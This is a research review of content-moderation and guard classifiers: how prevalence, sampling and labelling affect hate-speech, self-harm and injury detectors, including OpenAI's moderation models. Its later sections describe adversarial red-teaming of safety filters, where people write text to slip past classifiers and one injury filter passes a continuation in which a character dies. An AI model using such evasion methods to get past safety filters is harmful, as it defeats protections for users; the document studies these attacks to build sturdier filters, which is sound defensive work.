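Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, separated the effect of the ratio of toxic to normal comments from the effect of composition in the boosted Wikipedia dataset, which has 15,362 toxic comments and 144,324 normal ones. They trained their classifiers on comments from this dataset and tested them on tweets from two others.

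To study the ratio, they kept all the toxic comments and varied the number of normal ones. More normal comments meant more misses and fewer false alarms, as Bayes' rule predicts. The average F1 score hardly changed, from 0.896 with equal numbers to 0.899 with the full dataset. Tripling the amount of data at a fixed 1:1 ratio did not change the accuracy on any kind of tweet, so the extra normal comments probably mattered because they changed the ratio, not because they added data. This is better evidence than the Taiwanese comparison, where the ratio and the amount of safe text changed together.

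An automatic topic model classed 58% of the normal comments as being about Wikipedia's own business, such as editing, sources and deletions. A classifier trained only on these topics flagged far more normal tweets, because it had learned to associate normal text with Wikipedia and treated unfamiliar text as toxic.

Removing the normal comments on these topics from the full dataset reduced both kinds of error:

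| Test tweets | Errors after training on all comments | Errors without normal comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Generally abusive (misses) | 6% | 4% |
| Hateful (misses) | 38% | 33% |
| Racist (misses) | 65% | 60% |
| Sexist (misses) | 74% | 70% |
| Normal (false alarms) | 4% | 3% |

This removal also lowered the ratio of normal to toxic comments from about 9:1 to about 4:1. That change alone should have increased false alarms, but they fell slightly, so the improvement must have come from the kinds of comments that remained.

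The table also shows that the classifier caught nearly all the general abuse but missed most of the racist and sexist tweets, a difference that a single overall miss rate would hide. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute this difference partly to the dataset's uneven coverage of targeted groups and partly to its definition of toxicity, which is broader than racism or sexism.

### HateDay: a random sample of one day

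HateDay, a dataset released in 2024 and revised in 2025, tests detectors on hateful and other posts in the proportions people write them. It contains 240,000 random tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four countries, and annotators labelled every one. On average, 0.7% were hateful, or about 140 of the average 20,000 tweets for each language or country.

HateDay measured detectors' average precision on these tweets and on two more familiar kinds of test. The average was 87.2% on functional tests (short examples written to check specific abilities), 40% on academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

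Many of the false alarms were offensive posts that weren't hateful. Researchers usually define hate speech as an attack based on a characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or gender, so calling a football referee an idiot is offensive but not hateful. Offensive and hateful posts share much of their vocabulary, so a detector that relies on insulting words will confuse them.

The detectors missed hateful posts for a different reason. Academic datasets under-represent some of the groups that hateful tweets target, so detectors trained on them have had little chance to learn to recognize hate against those groups. Silcock and Löwe deliberately produced the same kind of failure by starting with only anti-Muslim examples.

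The team concluded that the detectors make too many errors to moderate posts without human oversight. Having moderators review flagged posts can work better across languages and countries, but it takes a lot of labour.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

The fall from 40% to 9.4% is weaker evidence than it looks that detectors trained on academic data lose their skill in real use, because average precision depends on prevalence. If a detector ranks posts at random, the hateful share of the posts it flags will be about the same as the hateful share of all posts at any threshold, so its average precision will about equal prevalence. Random ranking would therefore score 0.7% on HateDay and 31% on an academic dataset with the average hateful share for English.

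The table shows how this affects a hypothetical detector that separates hateful from safe posts equally well in every row (AUROC 0.92). Its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with the hateful scores two standard deviations higher on average.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Average precision by chance | Average precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 92% |
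| 31% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.7% | 0.7% | 22% |
| 0.16% | 0.16% | 9% |

Prevalence alone can therefore lower a detector's score from 86% to 22%. The HateDay scores also need to be adjusted for prevalence. A score of 9.4% is about 13 times chance, while 40% would be only 1.3 times chance if 31% of the academic posts were hateful. Comparing these multiples isn't fair either, because the maximum score of 100% is only about three times chance on the academic data. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector that scored 40% at a prevalence of 31% would score only about 1% at a prevalence of 0.7%, much less than the real detectors scored.

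This calculation is rough because the 31% describes English datasets, the HateDay averages combine several languages, and real scores don't follow exact bell curves. Still, the size of the fall is no reason to think the detectors ranked random tweets less accurately than academic ones. They may well have ranked them more accurately, because most random tweets look nothing like hate speech.

Error rates on particular kinds of posts are better evidence for a loss of skill, because they don't depend on how common each kind is. Examples include the false alarms on football tweets and the high miss rates on racist and sexist tweets. HateDay's error analysis also suggests a loss of skill, because the gaps in its detectors' training data match the groups they fail to protect. Running differently trained detectors on the same posts is another good test, because it keeps prevalence fixed.

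### NaijaHate: different training data, the same test

Tonneau and colleagues made this second kind of comparison on Nigerian Twitter. They drew separate pools for training and testing from a collection of 2.2 billion tweets, and had three annotators label each selected tweet.

For the first training sample, they searched for tweets that combined any of 89 hate-related keywords with any of 45 words for communities that Nigerian hate speech often targets. They trained a model on the results and used it to find a second sample. In each of 25 rounds, they labelled 100 tweets from the 10% that the model scored as most likely to be hateful, then retrained the model. This is a form of active learning, but uncertainty sampling would instead select the tweets with the least certain scores.

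They also built two test sets. One pooled the tweets that ten trained models had scored highest, and the other was random.

| Sample | Tweets | Hateful share | Hateful tweets with none of the search keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (training) | 1,607 | 33% | 7.5% |
| Active learning (training) | 2,405 | 25% | 72.5% |
| Highest-scored (test) | 1,965 | 50% | 70.8% |
| Random (test) | 29,999 | 0.16% | 93.8% |

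The random sample contained 49 hateful tweets, but 46 of them had none of the search keywords, so a search by keyword alone would have found only three. Active learning began with the same keywords but found much more varied hate speech, because the model could use other features of the tweets.

The keyword sample also misrepresented the ratio of offensive to hateful posts. It had about half as many offensive tweets (17%) as hateful ones (33%), while the random sample had ten offensive tweets (1.6% of the sample) for every hateful one. If a tweet's wording fits an insult and an attack on a group equally well, a model trained on the keyword sample would label it hateful, but in real traffic it is ten times as likely to be merely offensive. This fits the false alarms that HateDay reports.

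Tonneau and colleagues tested many models. Several were copies of XLM-T, a language model for social media text, each trained on a different hate speech dataset. The table gives average precision. Each model's held-out posts come from its own dataset, so the figures in that column aren't directly comparable.

| Model and training data | Held-out posts | Highest-scored tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
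| XLM-T, US posts (HateXplain) | 84.2% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T, Nigerian election and protest tweets (HSCodeMix) | 70.5% | 63.7% | 1.9% |
| XLM-T, hate against Fulani herdsmen (HERDPhobia) | 62.0% | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| XLM-T, NaijaHate | 79.0% | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| NaijaXLM-T, NaijaHate | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |

The last model, NaijaXLM-T, was also trained on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets before the labelled examples. Its score fell from 83.4% to 33.7%, a smaller drop than the lower share of hateful tweets alone would suggest. About 28% of its training examples were hateful, and under the bell-curve assumption a model that scored 83% at that share would score about 8% on the random tweets. As with HateDay, the random tweets seem to have been easier to rank than the labelled ones. The score is imprecise because it is based on only 49 hateful tweets, and its 95% interval runs from about 29% to 38%.

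The differences between rows are better evidence of skill. The first four models share an architecture and were tested on the same random tweets, but their scores ranged from 0.6% to 22.5%. The model trained on US posts did little better than chance on the highest-scored tweets, half of which were hateful. Some of its false alarms came from a Hausa phrase meaning "how are you", which contains a word that is an antisemitic slur in American English.

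Language and culture explain much of that gap, so it can't be attributed to keyword sampling alone. To isolate the effect of keyword sampling, Tonneau and colleagues cut the keyword and active-learning samples to the same size and class shares. Models trained on the active-learning sample ranked the random tweets significantly better, probably because their training examples were more varied. Moving the keyword-trained model's threshold wouldn't improve its ranking.

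Even the best model was far from able to moderate alone. No threshold gave it both precision and recall above 50%. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, about 9,200 a day for Nigerian Twitter, they would see 60% of the hateful tweets. Roughly one in ten of the tweets they reviewed would be hateful. To see 76% of the hateful tweets, they would have to review ten times as many.

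### The sample can change the labels

So far, the labels have been the same regardless of how researchers found the posts. But people may judge a borderline post differently depending on how many hateful posts they have recently seen.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. Those participants began to call some purple dots blue, even when the researchers told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, people counted a narrower range of colors as blue.

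A later study in the series used a task closer to content moderation. Participants judged 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Studies of airport screening and medical images had found the opposite, with people missing more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback can reverse the direction of the effect. Their participants also judged blue and purple dots, and the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. When participants weren't told whether their answers were right, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue, but when they were told after each answer, they called fewer blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so in effect their threshold for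 calling a dot blue had shifted.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined how the effect carries over to trained models. On a commercial labelling platform, 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. They received feedback on some images, whose answers were already known, and the rest needed labels. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels, but their share of the feedback images was 20% for some groups and 50% for others.

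People with 20% feedback missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the others. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms. Image classifiers trained on the labels showed the same pattern, although they learned from the same images. The choice of feedback examples changed how readily the classifiers flagged cells as cancerous.

Majority voting doesn't reliably fix such errors, because labellers who see the same mix of examples tend to err in the same direction. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. The students received no feedback in the main trials, but they knew the proportion in advance. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that when people don't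 know the prevalence, feedback can determine the direction of its effect.

Recalibration worked better. Epping and colleagues asked some labellers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, then used the images with known answers to rescale and shift the log-odds, first for each labeller and again for the average of nine labellers. In the group with 20% feedback, the combined labels then had a miss rate of about 9% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%, compared with a miss rate of 28% for combined yes-or-no labels.

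None of these experiments used social media posts, so we can only infer that the same thing happens with moderation labels. If it does, annotators who get no feedback would probably define hate more broadly in a random sample, where almost no posts are hateful, than in a keyword sample, where a third are. They would then call more offensive posts in the random sample hateful. Written guidelines may limit this, but Levari and colleagues' instructions to be consistent didn't prevent it. Even a small shift would matter, because NaijaHate's random sample has about 480 offensive tweets and 49 hateful ones. Relabelling one offensive tweet in ten as hateful would almost double the measured prevalence.

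## Public text and live traffic: OpenAI's moderation model and a self-harm detector

Academic researchers mostly work with public posts, but a company that runs a language model can also label what its own users type. OpenAI did this for its moderation model, which scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and for severe forms of the first three. Markov and colleagues described the model in a 2022 paper. OpenAI replaced the model in 2024, but the paper is still useful because it tested models trained on public, synthetic and live text on the same sample of real traffic.

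### Three streams

OpenAI's team began each round by taking a large random sample of traffic, masking personal information and scoring every item with the latest version of the model. They then chose items to label through three parallel streams. One took items at random, another took items that scored above a threshold in some category, and the third used uncertainty sampling, which took the items that scored closest to 0.5.

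The team then merged the streams and used metadata to even out the mixture, with weights proportional to the square root of the item count. A source with 100 times as many items as another, for example, would supply only ten times as many labels.

Lewis and Gale (1994) introduced the name "uncertainty sampling" in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, where they sorted news agency headlines into ten rare categories. They gave a simple classifier three examples of a category, then used it to choose 996 more headlines to label, four at a time. For headlines about Burma, 0.16% of the total, the F1 score was 0.65 when they labelled the headlines the classifier was least certain about and 0.20 when they labelled the highest-scoring ones. Labelling 1,000 random headlines usually produced a very poor classifier. They warned that the highest-scoring items tend to be redundant, and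 that choosing them works less well as the classifier improves.

They also noticed that a sample chosen this way is no longer random, so it can't directly show how common a category is or how well the classifier performs. OpenAI's random stream could supply those estimates.

Newer models can also reduce the number of labeled examples needed. *Is More Data Better?* (2022) reports that, in a simulation with abusive posts, a pretrained language model with active learning needed 300 of 20,000 examples (1.5%) to beat a baseline trained on all of them.

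### Testing the mixture against random selection

OpenAI compared its mixture with purely random selection. Both runs started with a model trained on 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 items of traffic, the selection method picked about 2,000, and the team labelled these and added them to the training set. The last two columns of the table apply the published shares to 6,000 labels.

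| Category | Share of random items | Share of actively chosen items | Examples from random selection | Examples from active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 89 | 1,532 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 29 | 595 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 10 | 185 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 5 | 111 |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 | 40 |

A model can learn very little about threats from two examples. After three rounds, active selection improved average precision on traffic more than random selection did in every category, and Markov and colleagues report a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories.

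The experiment tested the three streams together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The team also didn't try selecting for diversity. If the model confidently scores a kind of harm as safe, examples of it can enter the training set only through the random stream, where rare harms hardly ever appear. Silcock and Löwe's uncertainty sampling failed the same way on hate against religious groups that were missing from its first labels.

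Active selection raised the overall harmful share from 3.4% to about 40%. In principle, this needn't make the filter more cautious, although extra unsafe examples did so for Qwen3Guard. The three streams select items before anyone has labelled them, using only the text, its score and its metadata. As in the earlier example of selection by content alone, a model that fits such a sample well will still learn the right probabilities, and prior correction would wrongly lower them. This may not hold for OpenAI's full training set, which also includes public and synthetic examples whose labels needn't follow the same proportions as traffic.

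### Adding live traffic to public and synthetic text

In a separate experiment, the team trained models on three sets of data. The first held about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and web pages. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples to these, and the third also included 60,000 labelled items of traffic. The table gives the models' average precision on a validation set of traffic.

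| Category | Public | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The training set grew from 90,000 to 159,000 to 219,000 examples, which could explain some of the improvement. But the synthetic step added more examples than the traffic step and helped less in seven of the eight categories. The synthetic examples weren't a fair comparison for self-harm, though, because the team designed many of them to correct errors on hate. Adding another 60,000 public examples would have made a better comparison.

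A further test suggests that part of the problem was the form of the text. Traffic items were usually much longer than public ones and often included several worked examples for the language model to imitate. The team gave the moderation model 100,000 unlabelled traffic items and trained it alongside a second network that learned to tell traffic from public text, so that the model would represent the two in ways that were hard to distinguish. When all the labels came from public text, this raised average precision on self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the model had 60,000 labelled traffic items, the method added almost nothing for self-harm and slightly hurt performance on hate.

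The validation set had about 5,500 items. At the rates the paper reports, a random sample of that size would include only two to five items involving self-harm. So either OpenAI enriched the set with harmful items, which by itself raises average precision, or the self-harm scores depend on a handful of examples.

The paper gives no false-alarm or miss rates at a threshold. The rise from 0.063 to 0.621 means the model ranked self-harm much better, but a developer couldn't use it to work out how many safe requests the filter would block.

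### Phrases that are mostly harmful in the training set

The model tended to score the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful even on its own. Markov and colleagues suspected the cause was 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 hateful and four safe. A model that relied on the phrase alone would give it a score of 17/21, or 0.81. The examples came from HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that researchers wrote to test hate speech detectors. A test set doesn't need to match how often people mention immigrants harmlessly, so it can mislead a model that trains on it.

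The "#" sign also raised hate scores. Many of the hateful examples came from academic datasets that contained only short tweets, so the model had apparently learned to associate the sign with hate. Like the football words in Waseem and Hovy's data, the sign reflected how researchers had collected the examples. Raising the threshold would let through more harmless text with hashtags, but also hateful text that scored no higher.

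To find such clues, the team removed tokens from training examples one by one until the score fell below 0.8. On average, this cut an example from 722 characters to 16. The team estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were truly unsafe. The others included punctuation marks and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised. This search starts from high-scoring text, so it is better at finding the causes of false alarms than of misses.

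People red-teaming the model by hand found that words such as "black" raised its scores for hate and violence, even in a sentence about disliking black cats. An earlier version had confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. The team responded by generating synthetic sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". It labeled a sentence hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object such as a black blanket, so a model can't classify these sentences by just the insult or just the word "black". Adding the 69,000 synthetic examples raised average precision on hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

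These templates could also leave part of the problem in place. The ones the paper describes supply safe sentences about black objects but none about Black people or any other group, so within this set a word such as "Latino" would appear only in hateful examples. The rest of the training data may have offset this, but Markov and colleagues acknowledged that some bias remained. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could raise the sexual score.

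In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate. They tested the services between March and August 2024, just before OpenAI replaced its model. Their results for OpenAI include the kind of error rates that the 2022 paper left out. Half the examples in each test set were hateful.

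| Test set | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly implicit hate) | 0.872 | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Civil Comments (long comments) | 0.869 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | 0.873 | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| SBIC (stereotypes and implicit hate) | 0.811 | 9.0% | 53.4% |

The AUROC was almost the same on the first three sets, yet the false-alarm rate was seven times as high on HateXplain as on ToxiGen. The model separated hateful from safe text about equally well on both, but more of the HateXplain scores lay above the threshold. Some of the gap may also come from the datasets' different definitions of hate. A developer who chose a threshold on one kind of text could find the filter much more or less cautious on another. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers better explain how to set thresholds.

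### OpenAI's later models

The replacement, omni-moderation, builds on the language model GPT-4o and reads images as well as text. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages. It also reports that the new scores more accurately reflect the probability that content breaks the rules. That makes thresholds easier to choose, but scores that are accurate for one mix of content may not be accurate for another. Omni-moderation was still the current model in late 2026. In its developer guide, OpenAI says developers may need to recalibrate policies based on the scores when it updates the model.

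The sampling method has changed less than the model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a repeated cycle of real-world data, active learning, expert labelling and targeted synthetic examples, and refers readers to the 2022 paper for details. It still reports only average precision, and only on public data. The score for violence rose from 0.737 in the 2022 paper to 0.875, and the score for harassment rose from 0.619 to 0.832, while hate stayed at about 0.79. Because the earlier experiment found such a large gap between public text and traffic, these figures are weak evidence of how often the filter errs on what users send.

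OpenAI has also released models that need no labelled examples of a particular harm. A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when developers have too few samples to train a good classifier. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. This approach is also slow, so OpenAI runs smaller classifiers first to decide which content its internal version should assess. Harmful content that those classifiers miss may never reach the slower model.

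OpenAI published more about errors in November 2026, when it released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that its documentation covers the trade-off between precision and recall in detail. The documentation also gives results by group. The main signal missed about 39% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 9.7–15.5% for the other racial groups reported. The cause is unknown, and Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate it.

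### A self-harm detector trained on Reddit

Moderating a chatbot's answers is also difficult because a safe answer may discuss harm at length. OpenAI's developer guide warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag. If a filter was trained on social media posts, its training data may include few texts of this kind.

*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes IBM's use of a self-harm detector, trained on posts from two Reddit forums, on a language model's prompts and answers. Every training post from SuicideWatch counted as self-harm and every one from a forum for teenagers counted as safe, so the labels depended only on the forum. On held-out posts from the same forums, the detector had a false-alarm rate of 1.8% and a miss rate of 4.0%.

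Zhang and Ren then tested the detector on 20,000 items from internal chatbot logs, keeping only items on which five annotators agreed. Precision fell from 98% to 30%, and they call the detector almost unusable because of its false refusals. Yet its false-alarm rate on the logs was 0.37%, about a fifth of the rate on Reddit. The published rates imply that the logs contained 89 harmful items, or 0.45%, while about half of the Reddit posts were harmful. If the detector had kept its Reddit error rates, its precision on the logs would have been about 20%.

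The detector's real decline was in its miss rate, which rose from 4% to 64%. A lower threshold would have caught more harmful items, but probably with many more false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for hate speech detectors, bringing the miss rate back to 4% would have raised the false-alarm rate to nearly 30%.

Zhang and Ren proposed two causes, one of which was that language models write differently from people. To test this, they ran the Reddit test posts through a paraphrasing model. The miss rate rose from 4% to 30%, while the false-alarm rate barely changed, from 1.8% to 1.9%. They argue that paraphrasing preserved the meaning, since over 98% of the pairs of original and paraphrased posts scored above 0.8 on a similarity measure. But in one of their own examples, the paraphrase dropped the writer's statement about feeling alone, so some of the new misses may come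 from lost content. A paraphrased Reddit post also only roughly approximates a chatbot's answer.

The other proposed cause was that chatbot conversations cover far more topics than two forums do. Their remedy was to collect safe examples from the logs:

1. Run the Reddit-trained detector on chatbot logs.
2. Have people check the items it flags and pick out the false alarms.
3. Remove duplicates and check that the remaining false alarms are varied.
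4. Add them to the training data as a third class, "neutral", and retrain with equal numbers in each class.

When the new model runs, "neutral" counts as safe. Zhang and Ren also trained a simpler two-class version, for which they replaced the teenagers' posts in the training data with the false alarms. The table shows the results on the 20,000 log items, with counts calculated from the published rates.

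| Training data | False alarms | Misses (of 89) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts only | 74 | 57 | 30% |
| Reddit posts and false alarms from logs, three classes | 18 | 6 | 82% |
| SuicideWatch posts and false alarms from logs, two classes | 28 | 4 | 75% |

For the three-class version, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.37% to 0.09% and the miss rate from 64% to 6.7%.

The fall in false alarms is unsurprising, since the detector had now trained on many examples of its own mistakes, but the fall in misses is harder to explain. The remedy added no harmful examples and, in the three-class version, made them a smaller share of the training set. It also used alarming log items only when they were safe, as in the example of the developer and the alarming word. These changes should, if anything, have increased misses. Zhang and Ren didn't test why misses fell, but the first detector may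 have mostly learned to tell one forum's style from the other's, and the varied new examples may have made it rely more on what people wrote about self-harm.

The evaluation may also be too favourable. Zhang and Ren don't state whether they kept the 20,000 test items out of the logs that supplied the training examples. If they didn't, the new detector could have trained on some of the false alarms it later avoided. Requiring all five annotators to agree removed ambiguous items, which are probably the hardest to classify. The team built a second benchmark from user submissions, and one published example from it contains a post that the paper prints word for word as an example of its Reddit training data.

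On two public test sets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, both retrained versions had high accuracy but low precision and recall. Zhang and Ren blame labelling errors and the scarcity of self-harm examples in those sets. Scarcity can explain the low precision but doesn't by itself lower recall, so the detectors may also have struggled with text from outside IBM's logs.

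## Training on examples written to fool the filter: Redwood Research's injury classifier

Zhang and Ren retrained their self-harm detector on its own false alarms. Developers who worry about evasion instead retrain a filter on its misses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in 2022 on a deliberately simple task.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier is trained to reject any continuation that introduces an injury, including illness or death. After a rejection, the language model writes another continuation, up to 100 times. The injuries stand in for catastrophes that a future AI system must never cause, so the team wanted a filter with practically no misses.

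### Where the training data came from

The team started with story excerpts, each followed by a continuation from the language model. They picked excerpts likely to lead to injuries, so 10% of these continuations contained an injury, compared with 2.4% in a random sample. In three more rounds, they collected text that the current classifier accepted but that might contain an injury.

| Source | Training examples | Injurious |
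|---|---|---|
| Story excerpts | 166,210 | 10% |
| Examples that people wrote by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Rewordings by a language model | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewrites by people with software to help them | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors labelled all the adversarial text and judged only about a third of it injurious. The three rounds therefore also supplied about 12,500 safe examples, many of them probably close to the border between safe and injurious.

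Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers, adding one source of adversarial examples at a time. For every adversarial example they added, they removed a random story excerpt, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of examples. Adversarial examples made up 11% of the last classifier's training set.

### Three other choices that raised caution

Three choices unrelated to the adversarial examples made all four classifiers cautious. Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" when asked whether a continuation contained an injury, and the team counted "Unsure" as injurious. The team also included up to five copies of each injurious example. Five copies raise the injurious share of the first training set from 10% to about 36%. The team then set each classifier to block every continuation that scored about 0.2% or more.

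Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the filter's reliability to this low threshold. If the scores were accurate probabilities for the training ratio, a score of 0.2% would mean a real chance of injury of about 1 in 11,000 after prior correction. By Elkan's rule, blocking at that level makes sense if a miss is about 11,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Scores so close to zero probably aren't that accurate, so the figure is only a rough guide to how strict the filter was.

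The copying probably made little difference to what the classifiers blocked, because the team chose the threshold after training, by a rule based on the quality of the text that remained. In theory, five copies of each injurious example multiply the odds implied by every score by five. Without the copies, the same rule would have led to a threshold near 0.04% and blocked roughly the same continuations.

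### What the adversarial examples changed

Contractors using assistive software needed 13 minutes on average to find a new miss in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the software, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Later classifiers also caught more of the examples that had fooled earlier ones.

Results on ordinary text barely changed. The test set had 100,033 random continuations, of which 2,447 were injurious. Raters compared continuations from the filtered and unfiltered systems for the last column of the table, where 50% means that filtering did not reduce quality.

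| Training data | Threshold | Misses | False-alarm rate | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story excerpts only | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Plus handwritten examples | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus rewordings | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus assisted rewrites | 0.180% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Two or three misses are too few to compare. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so adversarial training could have halved or doubled the rate without this test detecting the change. Some of the labels are also in doubt. Labellers had no "Unsure" option for the test set because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, and the team later judged only one of the four distinct missed snippets to be clearly injurious.

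Ziegler soon described the results as weaker than the team had hoped. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) reported that at a threshold of 50%, the classifier would pass more than 99% of the held-out assisted rewrites, although about two thirds of them were injurious. It had barely learned to recognise these injuries and caught some only because its working threshold was so low. A colleague also needed just 40 minutes to find a continuation that the classifier scored at 0.10%, even though a character plainly dies in it.

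Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning quirks in how the contractors wrote their examples, much as OpenAI's model had learned to treat the "#" sign as a mark of hate. If so, the unchanged results on ordinary text are less reassuring. The adversarial examples may have left those results unchanged because the classifier learned so little from them.

### Why the false-alarm rate stayed near 25%

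All four versions of the classifier blocked about a quarter of safe text. For example, all four wrongly blocked a continuation in which a character's foot catches a piece of gravel. Only about 9% of the continuations the last version blocked contained an injury.

The small variation in false alarms is mostly a product of the threshold rule. For each classifier, the team took the lowest threshold that kept the preference for filtered text above 48%, allowing for sampling error. An appendix describes the rule differently, as a limit of 0.5 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far filtering changes the probabilities of what the language model writes. For a filter that rejects continuations and draws new ones until it accepts one, the divergence for a given prompt is

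−ln(share of continuations that the filter accepts).

Limiting this number largely determines how much the filter blocks and, because nearly all continuations are safe, its false-alarm rate. If adversarial training had raised every score, the threshold would have risen to match under the rule, and the false-alarm rate would have looked the same.

The thresholds are better evidence, and they all fell between 0.174% and 0.208%, so scores on ordinary text probably didn't move far. The trade-off between misses and false alarms also looked much the same for all four classifiers at thresholds from 0.01% to 10%, so the adversarial examples don't seem to have made the classifiers worse at ranking text either. The false-alarm rates of 24.5% and 27.8% differ by more than sampling error in the test set would explain. But each rate comes from a single network, the best of 25 that the team trained, so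 chance differences in training could explain the gap.

False alarms also do unusually little harm in this task. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler said the team measured quality because it seemed a better-motivated measure than the false-alarm rate. A story can continue in many ways, so the system can usually replace a rejected sentence with one that is just as good. Ziegler guessed that such a strict filter would do more damage on a task that allows less freedom. A guard model that blocks a user's question cannot replace it with another one.

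### Adversarial examples and ordinary comments

An earlier experiment at Facebook did find more false alarms. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers for offensive messages that it would mark safe. They collected 1,000 messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each. For comparison, other crowdworkers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. The researchers added nine safe chat messages for every offensive one in both sets.

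The adversarial messages were less obviously offensive than the ordinary ones. At most 2.6% of the adversarial messages in any round contained profanity, compared with 18.2% of the ordinary messages, and more of them used negation or figures of speech. On a test set of adversarial messages, the classifier trained on adversarial messages reached an F1 score of 67.6, compared with 41.8 for the classifier trained on ordinary messages. The next table gives the results on held-out Wikipedia comments, about a tenth of which were offensive. Its false-alarm rates are approximate, calculated from the published precision and recall.

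| Training data | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 18.5% | 1.5% | 85% |
| Plus ordinary offensive messages | 18.0% | 1.9% | 82% |
| Plus adversarial offensive messages | 13.9% | 3.6% | 71% |

Training on adversarially collected examples made the filter flag more of the comments that nobody had written to fool it. False alarms rose to about two and a half times their original rate, and misses fell by a quarter. The amount of new data and the ratio were the same in both comparison sets, so neither explains why the adversarial set had the larger effect.

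The threshold may explain part of the rise in false alarms. Dinan and colleagues tuned each classifier's final bias, which has the same effect as moving the threshold, on validation data that matched its new messages. They therefore effectively set the adversarially trained classifier's threshold to suit adversarial text, then applied it to Wikipedia comments. Redwood chose its thresholds on ordinary text, which would have hidden any such rise. A developer could probably remove some of the extra false alarms by choosing the threshold on ordinary comments, but Dinan and colleagues' paper gives no measure of ranking that would show how many.

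The two projects also collected different kinds of examples. Dinan and colleagues asked only for offensive messages, and the safe messages they added were friendly small talk. Their classifier therefore saw many new kinds of subtle offence but few harmless messages that resembled the offensive ones. Most of Redwood's adversarial examples, by contrast, turned out to be safe.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence in *Learning from the Worst* that such safe examples matter. Over four rounds, they collected about 40,000 entries from annotators trying to trick a hate speech classifier. In the first round, 65% of the entries were hateful. After training on that round's entries, the classifier caught 91% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck but wrongly flagged 33% of the safe ones, a higher share than before.

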